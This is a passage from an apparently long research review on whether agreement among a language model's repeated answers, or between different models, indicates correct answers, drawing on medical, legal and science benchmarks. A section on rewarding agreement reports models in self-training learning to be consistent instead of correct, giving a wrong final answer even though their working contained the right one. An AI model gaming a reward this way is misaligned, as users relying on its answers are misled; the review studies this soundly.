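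| Llama 3.1 70B | 92 | 17 | 18.5% |
| Mistral Large | 100 | 19 | 19.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 93 | 22 | 23.7% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 74 | 24 | 32.4% |

Mistral Large answered every question consistently but got 19 wrong, so filtering out inconsistent answers would have caught none of its errors.

The 100 questions seem harder than average. Mistral Large got 81% of them right but 87.9% of the full set, and GPT-4o can have got at most 89% right. So the share of consistent answers that are wrong would probably be lower on the full set.

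The high consistency is also partly due to the temperature setting. Workum and colleagues set the temperature to 0, so a model that gave a wrong option a probability of 55% and the right one 45% would choose the wrong option nearly every time. At temperature 1, it would choose the wrong option about 55% of the time. GPT-4o may therefore have repeated some of its 11 errors only because the temperature was 0.

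### Obstetrics and gynaecology questions

Penny-Dimri, Bachmann and colleagues (2025) gave the same model, GPT-4o, a harder test in *Reducing Large Language Model Safety Risks in Women's Health using Semantic Entropy*. They took more than 1,600 questions from a private collection for the membership examinations of the UK's Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists. They removed the answer options so that the model had to write a short answer, and drew ten answers to each question at temperature 1.

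GPT-4o's majority answer was right on only half of the questions. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.76, close to the 0.79 that Farquhar and colleagues found with older models on easier questions. The simpler version that only counts answers did almost as well, at 0.75. Perplexity, which measures how low a probability the model gave its own wording, reached 0.62. When the researchers lowered the temperature to 0.2, semantic entropy's AUROC fell to 0.71 and the simpler version's to 0.67, because the answers varied less. This is another reason to be careful with results at temperature 0.

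The first part of the examination mostly tests factual knowledge, and the second mostly tests clinical reasoning. GPT-4o answered 58% of the first part and 43% of the second correctly, and semantic entropy had AUROCs of 0.77 and 0.73 on the two parts. But when a model sorted the questions into knowledge and reasoning, semantic entropy did slightly better on the reasoning questions. Neither difference is large enough to show that agreement is more informative for one kind of question.

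Three specialists also checked the answers to 105 questions. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.97 when measured against their marking. The specialists judged 90% of the unanimous answers correct. The percentages in the paper imply that this was 19 answers out of 21, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 71% to 97%.

The near-perfect AUROC is also hard to trust. The study counted a question as wrong if two groups of answers tied for the largest, so the model was wrong by definition whenever all ten answers differed. This favours any measure of spread. The specialists' marks are puzzling as well. When all ten answers fell into one group, the specialists judged the group's meaning to be right 90% of the time, but the single answer with the lowest perplexity only 57% of the time. These figures should be about the same if all the answers in a group mean the same thing. The specialists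 found the grouping fully successful on only 30% of the questions, which may explain part of the gap. The AUROC of 0.76 is the safer estimate because it comes from many more questions, though the rule about ties applies there too.

The two GPT-4o studies show that the error rate among accepted answers isn't enough to describe a filter. That rate was similar in both studies, at 11.5% in intensive care and 9.5% (2 of 21) in obstetrics. In intensive care, the filter accepted 96 of 100 answers, including at least 11 of the 15 or fewer that were wrong. In obstetrics, a filter that required unanimity would have accepted only 21 of 105 answers, including two of about 80 that were wrong. The difference probably comes mainly from the temperature and the lack of answer options, though the questions also differed.

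### Self-consistency and known medical mistakes

Hospitals might also use consistency to choose between models. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) found a reason for caution in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, though they studied a different kind of consistency. They asked a model to write something with a particular property and then asked it whether the text had that property. For example, the model had to alter a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became correct, and then answer the altered question. It was consistent if it chose "none of the above".

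The researchers scored ten models this way and compared the scores with how often each model reproduced mistakes from a physician-validated collection. The more consistent models reproduced more of the mistakes, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy on ordinary medical questions. An increase of 0.1 in consistency, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was associated with about 12% higher odds of reproducing a mistake (p = 0.036).

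The relationship held only between models. Within a single model, consistency on a medical concept did not predict the error rate on that concept (p = 0.66). The study therefore gives no reason to distrust a particular answer because it is consistent, but it suggests that a hospital shouldn't assume the more consistent of two equally accurate models is safer.

Even that advice is based on only ten models and a selected set of mistakes. The relationship is also much weaker without one of the twelve tests, in which a model writes a correct answer with incomplete reasoning and then judges it. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that a model can score as consistent because it tends to approve whatever it reads.

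### Law school admission questions

The Law School Admission Test (LSAT) is an entrance examination, so it tests logical reasoning and reading comprehension, not legal knowledge. Each question has five options. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) gave eight reasoning models an official 77-question test, released after all the models had been trained, and 1,037 questions from ten older tests. Each model answered every question five times.

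The six larger models gave the same answer all five times on 92% to 97% of the official questions. After voting, each was wrong on only one to three of them, which is too few to study. The older questions produced more errors. The counts in this table follow from the published percentages:

| Model | Unanimous | First answer wrong | Corrected by the vote | Majority answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
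| GPT-5 | 92.8% | 28 | 18 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.7% | 25 | 14 | 14 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 92.8% | 29 | 14 | 17 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 91.7% | 30 | 13 | 21 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94.9% | 30 | 9 | 23 |
| QwQ-32B | 88.9% | 57 | 11 | 53 |

(Voting also turned up to seven right first answers into wrong ones, which is why some rows don't subtract exactly.)

Ku writes that when these models missed a question, they typically chose the same wrong answer all five times. The table only partly supports this. Voting corrected at least 18 of GPT-5's 28 first-answer errors, which it could do only if the five answers to those questions differed. Ku's description may be true of the errors that remained after voting, but the published totals don't show how many of those were unanimous.

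GPT-5 was much more accurate on these questions when its repeated answers agreed. It gave the same answer every time on about 962 of them, and at most 10 of those answers (1%) were wrong. On the other 75 questions, its first answer was wrong at least 18 times (24%).

However, GPT-5's first answers may have been unusually poor in this experiment. In a separate run with one answer per question, it missed only 12 of the 1,037 questions. When Ku shuffled the answer options, GPT-5 missed 10 of those 12 again. Gemini 2.5 Pro repeated 12 of its 15 errors and Claude Opus 4 repeated 16 of its 22, but Kimi K2 Thinking repeated only 14 of its 29. The models often missed the same questions after the shuffle, though they may have chosen a different wrong option the second time.

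The two small models in the study, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, gave the same answer in every sample on only 35% and 45% of the older questions. A better way of choosing between samples could correct some of their errors. Ku trained the 7-billion-parameter model to score the quality of its own reasoning and had it pick the highest-scoring of five answers. This method got 63.6% of the questions on the official test right, compared with 55.8% for voting. On nine questions, it picked a right answer that only one or two of the five samples had given.

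### How errors change as models improve

Better models make fewer errors, but a larger share of their errors seems to be consistent. In the intensive care study, GPT-3.5-turbo was consistently wrong on 24 questions and inconsistent on 26, while GPT-4o was consistently wrong on 11 and inconsistent on 4. The study doesn't report how many of the inconsistent answers were wrong. If half of them were, consistent errors made up about 65% of GPT-3.5-turbo's errors and 85% of GPT-4o's.

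Tan and colleagues found a similar shift on trivia and school science questions, but there the number of stable errors stayed the same or rose slightly as models grew. On the intensive care questions, stable errors fell by more than half. Better models can therefore make fewer stable errors too, but their inconsistent answers seem to decline faster.

The LSAT results only partly fit this pattern. Voting corrected the largest share of first-answer errors for GPT-5 (18 of 28), which also had the fewest errors after voting, and the smallest share for QwQ-32B (11 of 57), the least accurate of the six larger models. But when the answer options were shuffled, GPT-5 was among the models most likely to miss the same questions again, which does fit the pattern. A rising share of stable errors is therefore a likely trend, but a new model may not follow it.

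If the trend continues, a consistency filter will catch a smaller share of a model's errors, even as the answers it accepts become more accurate.

Easy examinations will also become less useful for measuring what share of a model's errors are stable. Researchers need about 100 independent errors to estimate that share to within ten percentage points. A model that is wrong 1% of the time, as GPT-5 was on the LSAT after voting, would have to answer about 10,000 questions to make that many errors.

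## Controlled experiments on why wrong answers repeat

GPT-4.1 was more consistent than GPT-4.1 mini without being more accurate, but the two models differ in too many ways for a comparison to show why. To find a cause, researchers have to change one thing and keep the rest the same. They have tried this with a model's reasoning mode, the order of the answer options, the documents a system looks up before answering, and the reward used in training.

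### Switching reasoning on and off

Qwen3 models have a thinking mode, which produces a long chain of reasoning before the answer, and a non-thinking mode. Both modes use the same parameters, so Althoubi could compare each model with itself. Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B answered each of 1,171 questions eight times in each mode, at temperature 0.6. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, MMLU-Pro and three mathematics sets (MATH-500, AIME and AMC).

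Althoubi measured how often wrong answers match with a collision index:

collision index = matching pairs of wrong samples ÷ all pairs of wrong samples

Suppose two of the eight samples are right, four give the wrong answer B and two give the wrong answer C. The six wrong samples make 15 pairs. Six of those pairs match on B and one on C, so the index is 7 ÷ 15, or 0.47. It would be 1 if all six wrong samples matched and 0 if they all differed. The average over questions with at least two wrong samples was:

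| Benchmark | 8B, reasoning off | 8B, reasoning on | 32B, reasoning off | 32B, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 0.650 | 0.771 | 0.609 | 0.744 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.601 | 0.748 | 0.590 | 0.771 |
| MATH-500 | 0.379 | 0.509 | 0.297 | 0.487 |
| AIME | 0.141 | 0.263 | 0.096 | 0.193 |
| AMC | 0.218 | 0.253 | 0.163 | 0.594 |

The index rose in all ten comparisons. If reasoning had no effect, that would happen about once in a thousand tries, though the comparisons aren't fully independent because they use only two models and the same questions.

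With reasoning on, a model makes fewer mistakes, so its index covers fewer and harder questions. On MATH-500, the 8B model had at least two wrong samples on 25 problems with reasoning on and 117 with it off. Wrong answers to hard questions might match more often regardless of reasoning, so Althoubi repeated the comparison on questions where both modes gave at least two wrong samples. The index was still higher with reasoning on in all nine comparisons that had enough questions, by a median of 0.124. For the 8B model on GPQA, the difference was 0.129 (95% confidence interval 0.059 to 0.199). On the mathematics sets, every interval included zero, so the evidence is stronger for multiple-choice questions.

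This is good evidence that Qwen3's thinking mode makes its wrong answers match more often, but thinking mode explains only part of the repetition on GPQA. If wrong answers were spread evenly over the three wrong options, they would match a third of the time. The 8B model's wrong answers matched 65% of the time with thinking mode off and 77% with it on, so most of the excess over chance was present even with it off. With thinking mode off, the model still wrote an average of 1,922 tokens per GPQA question, compared with 9,458 with it on, so the experiment compares short working with long reasoning.

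### Why voting did not suffer

More matching among wrong answers should make voting less effective, but reasoning also made the models answer correctly more often. Althoubi counted the questions on which fewer than half of the samples were right, because matching errors can decide the vote only on these questions. Reasoning cut the average share of such questions from 36.9% to 13.6%. The improvement was much smaller on GPQA, where the share fell from 47.0% to 33.9% for the 8B model and from 38.8% to 27.3% for the 32B model.

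Overall, the two effects roughly cancelled. The study also included two Olmo 3 models that reason and two Gemma 3 models that don't, making four set-ups with reasoning and four without. On MATH-500, voting over eight samples raised accuracy by 1.1 percentage points with reasoning and 3.5 without. But the reasoning models had fewer errors to correct, and voting removed about a quarter of the errors in both groups. On GPQA, voting helped the reasoning models more, raising their accuracy by 5.3 points compared with 3.5 for the others.

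Reasoning may have done the expected harm on questions where only a minority of the samples were right. Voting still produced the right answer on 9.8% of these questions with reasoning and 14.4% without, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.10).

Reasoning hardly changed how well agreement ranked answers on GPQA. For the 8B model, the AUROC was 0.735 with reasoning off and 0.742 with it on. For the 32B model, it was 0.772 with reasoning off and 0.773 with it on. Right answers probably became more consistent too. Over all the benchmarks except MATH-500, the AUROC fell by about 0.06 for both models with reasoning on.

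Althoubi suggests that reasoning explains why agreement failed to identify wrong majorities in Bahuguna's study of voting on GPQA. That seems unlikely, because neither of Bahuguna's models was a reasoning model.

### Weighting votes by confidence

Weighting each sample's vote by the model's confidence might let a right answer win where it would lose a plain vote, if the model is more confident in the samples that give that answer. Althoubi tested seven weighting methods on eight model set-ups and five benchmarks, for a total of 280 combinations. Six methods each used one signal, such as the answer's probability or the length of the reasoning, and the seventh combined all six signals.

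No combination beat a plain count after Althoubi corrected for the number of tests. Five had a p-value below 0.05 before the correction, fewer than the 14 expected by chance. Weighted and plain votes gave the same result in 98.5% of cases, and in the rest the weighted vote was right 56.3% of the time. With eight samples per question and so few changed results, the experiment could have missed a small benefit, but not a large one.

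Reasoning may also change what a confidence signal means. In the combined method, a high answer probability counted in an answer's favour for the 8B model with reasoning off, but against it with reasoning on. This doesn't prove that high probability alone would be a sign of a wrong answer with reasoning on, because the method weighed five other signals at the same time. The reversal also didn't appear in the 32B model, where high probability counted against an answer in both modes.

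### When a sample settles on its answer

Bahuguna's measurements suggest a reason an answer's probability is a poor guide. Bahuguna drew 64 new samples per GPQA question from Qwen2.5-7B and recorded the difference in log probability, in nats, between the letter the model gave and the next most likely letter.

Certainty was still extremely high in samples that disagreed with the majority. On 69 questions that Bahuguna had set aside for this test, their median margin was at least 20.4 nats, or odds of more than 700 million to one. Over the whole benchmark, 82% of right samples had a margin above 10 nats, compared with 76% of wrong ones. But when Bahuguna compared right and wrong samples of the same question, there was no clear difference (−1.4 percentage points, with an interval from −5.0 to 2.2). Only this second comparison matters for voting, because a vote chooses between answers to the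 same question.

Bahuguna infers that the reasoning has settled the answer by the time the model writes the answer letter. If so, samples disagree because they followed different lines of reasoning, and the model's certainty at the end reflects only that each line reached a conclusion. But these measurements come from finished samples, so they can't show when the model settled on an answer.

*When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence* (2026) describes a more direct test, using questions that came with supporting passages. The researchers edited the model's own reasoning, replacing the right answer with the title of an irrelevant paragraph. Across four sizes of Qwen3, this made between 39.9% and 63.6% of previously right answers wrong, even though the supporting passages were still in the prompt. The conclusion in the reasoning therefore has a strong causal effect on the final answer. This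 experiment doesn't explain why a model would repeatedly reach the same wrong conclusion when nobody has edited its reasoning.

Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*, removed the last quarter of each chain of reasoning and had the model write a new ending. They tested five reasoning models on one set of science problems and three sets of mathematics problems. For GPT-OSS-120B on the science problems, the new ending reached the original answer 66.0% of the time when that answer was right and 22.3% of the time when it was wrong. Right answers were repeated more often than wrong ones in all 20 combinations of model and benchmark, by 7 to 60 percentage points.

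This result may be compatible with Bahuguna's, even though a model that had settled on a wrong answer should give it again. Bahuguna measured certainty after the reasoning was complete, while Iwase and colleagues cut off the end of the reasoning. If a sample reaches its wrong answer late, the model would be certain of it in Bahuguna's experiment but could give a different answer in Iwase's. The models also differ, because Qwen2.5-7B is not a reasoning model.

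The low rate for wrong answers is weak evidence about stable errors, because Iwase and colleagues averaged only over problems with at least one right and one wrong sample. This excludes any problem that a model got wrong every time. On the excluded problems, the new endings would probably produce the same wrong answer again.

Right answers could also come back more often than wrong ones even if correct reasoning is no harder to disturb. Suppose 30% of a model's samples give the right answer and the other 70% are split evenly among seven wrong ones. If the model then started over from scratch, the right answer would come back 30% of the time and each wrong one only 10%.

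The method is still useful for voting. Iwase and colleagues gave more weight to answers that came back, and matched plain voting's best accuracy with a median of 4.6 times fewer tokens. They also proved that when a question has only two candidate answers, the right one can win with less than half of the samples if it comes back more often than the wrong one. If the right answer came back 66.0% of the time and the wrong one 22.3%, the right one would need only about 25% of the samples. This advantage would disappear if the wrong answer came back nearly every time.

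Althoubi's weights used only signals from the original samples and did not improve on plain voting. This result is consistent with that, because writing new endings produces additional answers to compare.

### The order of the options

On a multiple-choice test, a model's samples can agree because the model favours a particular answer position. Ding tested this on 48 GPQA questions, with each of the four letters being the right answer to 12 of them. GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 answered each question 50 times with the options in their original order and 50 times in each of two random orders.

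Reordering lowered the accuracy of mini's majority answers from 0.50 (95% confidence interval 0.35 to 0.65) to 0.29 (0.19 to 0.41). GPT-4.1's fell from 0.46 to 0.39. The two intervals for mini overlap, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

It is also unclear why reordering the answers would lower accuracy. Both models chose the letter D only about 15% of the time instead of 25%, but this should lower accuracy about as much in the original order as in a random one, because the right answers were originally spread evenly over the letters. The drop could be partly chance. The models may also have seen some of the questions in training and remembered the letter of the answer.

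The changes in the majority answers are better evidence that position matters. Mini's majority answer had the same content in every order on only 35% of the questions, and GPT-4.1's on 56%. Some narrow majorities would change in a rerun with the same order, but mini's mean agreement on GPQA was about 0.8, so most of its majorities should stay the same.

When the answer options stay in one fixed order, agreement among samples therefore partly measures how the question is laid out. Shuffling the options before each sample would fix this, because a preference for a letter would then make the answers disagree. Position can't be the only cause of repeated errors, because Althoubi's models also gave matching wrong answers to mathematics problems that had no options.

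### Shared retrieved text

Many AI systems look up documents and add passages from them to the prompt, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. If the same misleading passage is used for every sample, all the answers may contain the same mistake. *When Confidence Takes the Wrong Path* (Julka, 2026) calls this "retrieval-state lock-in". One question was which pharaoh the temple in front of the Osireion, an ancient Egyptian monument, honours. The right answer is Seti I, but the system looked up material about Ramesses II, who had a temple nearby, and answered "Ramesses II" in all five samples.

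Julka tested GPT-4o-mini in two systems on medical, biomedical and general-knowledge questions, with five samples per question at temperature 1. The first system searched for passages similar to the question, and 59% of its 280 wrong answers did not vary across samples. The second mainly followed links between people, places and concepts in a graph, and 42% of its 339 wrong answers did not vary. Taking more samples made little difference. In a smaller test of the first system with 20 samples per question, 68% of the errors on one set of multi-step questions still did not vary.

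These percentages don't show that retrieval caused the repetition, because the model might have repeated the same wrong answers without any documents. Julka also tried two interventions, but neither establishes whether retrieval was the cause.

The first experiment forced the second system to rely on the graph alone for two of the question sets, and the share of errors without variation rose to 84%. Julka acknowledges that this change altered several parts of the system at once. In 158 of the 178 unvarying errors, the system found nothing in the graph, so the model answered from memory. These cases show that a model can repeat a mistake when retrieval fails, but the mistakes didn't come from retrieved passages.

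The second intervention used this graph-only system on 100 medical questions and varied which passages each sample received. The average overlap between the samples' passages fell from 0.67 to 0.29, but the number of unvarying errors stayed at 24. The system had found no passages to vary for any of those 24 questions, so the unchanged count is not evidence against the retrieval explanation.

Julka found that wrong answers varied less when the samples' retrieved material overlapped more, with rank correlations between −0.23 and −0.30 over 74 errors. This fits the idea that shared text leads the samples to the same answer, but the correlation is weak and the questions may differ in other ways. A better test would be to replace the misleading passages with correct ones in cases like the Osireion question and check whether the answer changes.

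### Rewarding agreement

Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to produce the kinds of answers that earn a reward. The reward often depends on an answer key, but in *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained models without one. They sampled 64 answers to each question and treated the most common one as correct. Answers that matched it earned a reward of 1, and all others 0.

Suppose ten samples from a model split 6, 3 and 1 across three answers. This reward pushes the first answer's share towards 100%. Accuracy on the question then rises from 60% to 100% if the first answer is right, but falls from 30% to zero if the second is. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that the probability of the model's most likely answer approaches 1 under this kind of reward, whether or not the answer is true. Agreement would then be close to 1 on every question, so it couldn't help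 separate right answers from wrong ones.

The effect on accuracy varied widely between benchmarks. Zuo and colleagues trained each model separately on the questions of each benchmark, without the answers, and then tested it on the same questions:

| Model | AIME 2024, before | AIME 2024, after | GPQA Diamond, before | GPQA Diamond, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 7.7% | 15.8% | 24.9% | 26.1% |
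| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9% | 40.2% | 29.1% | 27.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.9% | 23.3% | 31.8% | 33.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9% | 24.0% | 33.2% | 37.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6% | 10.0% | 30.8% | 34.1% |
| Qwen3-8B (non-thinking) | 26.9% | 46.7% | 48.1% | 53.0% |

Every model improved on AIME, while the changes on GPQA ranged from a loss of 1.4 points to a gain of 4.9. One likely reason for the small gains is that many majority answers on GPQA were wrong, so the training often rewarded mistakes.

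Zuo and colleagues also found that trained models could become more accurate than the majority votes of the original model. Sharpening the model's existing preference on each question could not produce this result by itself. What a model learns on one problem can also help it with others, which makes its later votes more accurate. In their tests, training on one benchmark also raised accuracy on others.

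*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) reports that rewarding models for self-consistency initially worked about as well as training them with the correct answers, but that the models later learned to be consistent instead of correct, which put them at risk of a collapse in performance. The researchers suggest stopping the training early or choosing the order of the problems more carefully.

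*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives an extreme example of repeated wrong answers on science questions. After 846 steps of training on majority votes, Qwen2.5-3B gave the final answer 0 both to a question about a sucrose solution and to one about the maximum speed of a wheel. All its samples agreed, so it received the full reward. Its working still contained the right answers, 68.4 g and τ₀/k. The model could still solve these problems, but training had led it to give the same final answer every time because that brought a higher reward.

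Information from outside the model can interrupt this process. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how a popular wrong answer gains votes from round to round, and uses external tools to check answers before rewarding them. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) covers several safeguards that don't use outside checks, including one that intervenes when right answers start to disappear from the votes. The survey notes that the reward in these methods still depends on the model's own answers.

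Rewarding agreement can therefore cause a model to repeat wrong answers. These experiments don't show that this explains the stable errors of GPT-4.1 or other commercial models, because they don't show that the developers used such a reward. In any model trained this way, high agreement is weaker evidence of a right answer, since the training would have raised agreement on wrong answers too.

### Causes that remain conjectures

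Mistakes in the training data are a natural explanation for stable errors such as the false claim about aluminium that Tan and colleagues found, but none of these experiments tested that explanation. A controlled test would train two models on datasets that are identical except that only one includes that claim.

Searching a model's training data for its stable wrong answers would take fewer resources but be less conclusive. Outsiders can't do this for most models, but Olmo 3's training data is public. In Althoubi's study, the wrong answers of Olmo-3-Think-32B on GPQA matched 72% of the time, so that model would be a reasonable place to start.

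Post-training may also cause wrong answers to repeat, and Ding suggests it as the reason for GPT-4.1's high agreement. The closest controlled evidence is Nakkiran and colleagues' comparison of three versions of Mistral-7B, which measured calibration rather than whether wrong answers matched. Calculating the collision index for the same model before and after post-training would test Ding's suggestion more directly.

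The type of mistake may also affect how often a wrong answer repeats. In Iwase and colleagues' experiment, wrong answers usually repeated more often in mathematics (about 25% to 60% of the time) than in science (about 15% to 40%). They suggest that a miscalculation may consistently lead to the same wrong result, whereas a gap in scientific knowledge leaves the model guessing. If that is right, expert questions that require long calculations could produce more stable errors than questions about obscure facts. Iwase and colleagues propose testing this in future work by comparing calculation-heavy problems with conceptual ones.

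## Comparisons between different models

If a model repeats a wrong answer because of something peculiar to its own training, a model from another developer will probably answer differently, and the disagreement will expose the mistake. If both models learned the same mistake, the second will confirm it. How often that happens depends on two rates:

share of errors repeated = chance that the second model is also wrong × chance that it then gives the same wrong answer

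If a second model is wrong on 60% of the questions that the first gets wrong, and their wrong answers match half of the time, the second model repeats 30% of the first one's errors and disagrees with it on the other 70%. Many studies measure only how often the models miss the same questions or only how often their wrong answers match, which makes the studies' results look more contradictory than they are.

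### Stable errors that a second model avoids

In the most encouraging result, from Tan and colleagues, Llama3.1-70B made the same stable error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B had made one.

This comparison probably overstates how different the two models' mistakes are. Llama3.1-70B is five times as large as the other model, so it may have been able to answer more of the questions. The strict definition of a stable error also leaves out some of the overlap, because a wrong answer that Llama gave in 14 of its 15 samples would not count as shared.

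### Using a second model to read the answers

Tan and colleagues used the difference between models to improve their probe, which predicts errors from a model's hidden state. For the cross-model probe, they also give the question and the answer to a second model, train another probe on that model's hidden state, and combine the two:

combined score = (1 − λ) × score from the first model + λ × score from the second model

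They set λ, a number between 0 and 1, to whatever works best on a separate set of questions. The second model only reads the answer and doesn't write one of its own, so the method is cheap to run. The AUROCs on stable errors, with probes trained and tested on the same dataset, were:

| Model that answered | SciQ, own probe | SciQ, cross-model probe | TriviaQA, own probe | TriviaQA, cross-model probe |
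|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| Mistral 12B | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.85 |

The average gain was larger when the probes were trained on one dataset and tested on the other (from 0.75 to 0.83) than when they were trained and tested on the same one (from 0.81 to 0.86). That is promising for expert subjects, which have few questions with known answers to train on.

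Much of the gain may come from the second model's greater knowledge rather than from its making different mistakes. For answers by Qwen2.5-7B on SciQ, a probe on Qwen2.5-72B alone scored 0.87, and adding the smaller model's own probe didn't improve it. Llama3.1-70B also did nearly as well alone (0.87) as in combination (0.88). But a different model can help a little even when its probe is slightly worse than Qwen2.5-7B's own, as adding Llama3.2-3B's raised the score from 0.83 to 0.85.

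Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, found something similar with 15 open models that judged whether claims were true. They trained a detector on two models' internal states to find false claims that both had accepted, but it did no better than one trained on the better single model. Ordinary probes, trained only to tell true claims from false ones, did better than both detectors, with an AUROC of 0.90.

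All these probes need labelled examples. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, avoid this by measuring how low a probability a second model gives to the words of the first model's answer. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, this method had a mean AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the uncertainty in the first model's own token probabilities. But on TriviaQA questions with a supporting passage, Llama-3-8B's own probabilities scored 0.89, higher than the 0.77 for Qwen-7B's probabilities on the same answers. The models had at most 8 billion parameters. Gorbett and Jana also note that using semantic entropy or having the second model answer the question itself gives a higher AUROC, but takes 10 to 100 times as much computation.

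### How often two models choose the same wrong option

Results from multiple-choice tests are less favourable. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 four-option questions from Stanford's Helm leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same option 60% of the time on average, against 33% if they had picked at random among the wrong options. Among 349 models on Hugging Face's leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, two models that were both wrong chose the same option 42% of the time, against 13% for random choice.

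Models from the same company matched more often, but so did accurate models from different companies. The paper's regression predicts a match rate of about 74% for two models from different companies whose accuracies are both one standard deviation above the Helm average. This may be because better models are converging on the same beliefs, or because accurate models fail mainly on questions with an especially tempting wrong option or a wrong answer key, where their answers would match anyway.

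Ding made the same comparison on 46 questions from GPQA Diamond, using GPT-4.1 and three Claude models from Anthropic, with ten samples per question from each Claude model:

| Claude model | Both models wrong | Same wrong option | Match rate | Match rate expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 15 | 10 | 67% | 31% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 10 | 71% | 38% |
| Opus 4.7 | 12 | 6 | 50% | 27% |

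The chance figures account for each model's preference for certain option letters. The excess is statistically clear for Haiku (p = 0.003) and Sonnet (p = 0.005) but not for Opus (p = 0.07). Repeated sampling would have given little warning of these shared errors, because mean agreement across samples was between 0.84 and 0.93 for GPT-4.1 and between 0.70 and 0.87 for the Claude models. All four models were wrong on six of the 46 questions. On one question, every model answered D but the answer key gives B, so the key may be wrong.

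Preferences for particular answer letters don't account for wrong options that attract every model. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, corrected for these options in a study of 38 models on ten benchmarks, including GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam. For each pair of models, they used the other 36 to estimate how often two wrong answers to the same question match. They then tested whether pairs that write differently share fewer errors than this baseline predicts. They measured differences in writing by compressing the models' replies to unrelated chat prompts, since similarly structured texts compress better together.

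Pairs of models that wrote more differently shared fewer wrong answers. The average rank correlation was only −0.22, but it was stronger on GPQA Diamond (−0.34) and Humanity's Last Exam (−0.45). Choosing panels of five models by how differently they wrote reduced wrong majority answers by about a tenth compared with equally capable panels, from 12.7 to 11.4 per 100 questions.

### Errors shared because the questions are hard

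Two models can also fail on the same questions without sharing a misconception. In their finance study, Zhang and colleagues compared GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on 4,264 observations, each pairing one question with one kind of alteration. Both models were wrong on 282 observations, and consistently wrong on 159 of these. If their errors were independent, we would expect them to share about 45. Zhang and colleagues compare this number with the 159, but the 45 includes shared errors of every kind, so it should be compared with the 282.

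Even this sixfold excess could come from difficulty alone. Suppose all the errors fall on the hardest 16% of the observations, where each model is wrong 64% of the time, independently of the other. Each model is then wrong on about 10% of all observations, as in the study, and both are wrong on 0.16 × 0.64 × 0.64, or about 6.6% (280 observations).

The count also includes cases where the models gave different wrong answers. The observations are altered versions of at most 800 questions, so the 282 shared errors may come from only about 50 questions.

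Zhang and colleagues conclude that combining models doesn't detect these failures, but they didn't test any combination. Judging by their results, combining models would probably detect some. If the models had similar error rates, each was wrong on about 440 observations, and the other was right on about 155 of those, or about a third.

Gorbett and colleagues give a formula that separates the effect of error rates from the effect of correlation. It applies to true-or-false claims, where two models that are both wrong have necessarily given the same wrong answer. If the models wrongly accept shares p₁ and p₂ of the false claims, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, then:

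share of false claims that both accept = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If each model has a 20% error rate and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both models accept 9.8% of the false claims. Reducing the correlation to 0.26 lowers this to 8.2%. Reducing both error rates to 15% instead, at the original correlation, lowers it to 6.8%.

In one version of the experiment, pairs of models from different families had a lower correlation than pairs from the same family (0.26 versus 0.36), but they still jointly accepted 8.9% of the false claims, compared with 9.8% for same-family pairs. With another type of probe, pairs from different families shared slightly more errors than same-family pairs. Choosing models from different developers is therefore a weak reason to expect independent mistakes, and the second model's accuracy may matter more. On average, disagreement between the two models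 exposed about 40% of the more accurate model's errors.

### Questions without answer options

In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) had four models from different developers answer each question once. When all four agreed, they were right 99.5% of the time on the mathematics set MATH-500 but only 76.9% on GPQA Diamond. Two models that guess are much less likely to match when they have to write their own answers, as on MATH-500, than when they choose from a list, as on GPQA Diamond.

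The GPQA figure is based on only 26 unanimous answers, six of which were marked wrong. Liu inspected all six and found that two were correct but in a format the grader rejected. Counting those two as right raises the figure to 85%. In a third case, the models gave an enthalpy of 1,900 kJ/mol where the answer key gives 11.44 kJ/g, which Liu describes as the same quantity in different units. In another, all four models calculated that a particle makes 2,500 revolutions in an accelerator, while the key gives 3,536. Liu attributes this error to a shared modelling assumption, since arithmetic slips would have produced different numbers.

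Liu describes GPQA as multiple-choice, but these answers are written out, and the panel's overall accuracy of 37% is low for such models. The models may therefore have answered without seeing the options, which would also explain why they so rarely all agreed.

Liu also measured how strongly errors on GPQA were correlated, and found a correlation of 0.60 between samples from one model, 0.43 between models of the same family and 0.46 between models of different families. Asking a different model therefore made errors more independent than asking the same model again, but choosing one from a different family did not reduce the correlation further on these questions.

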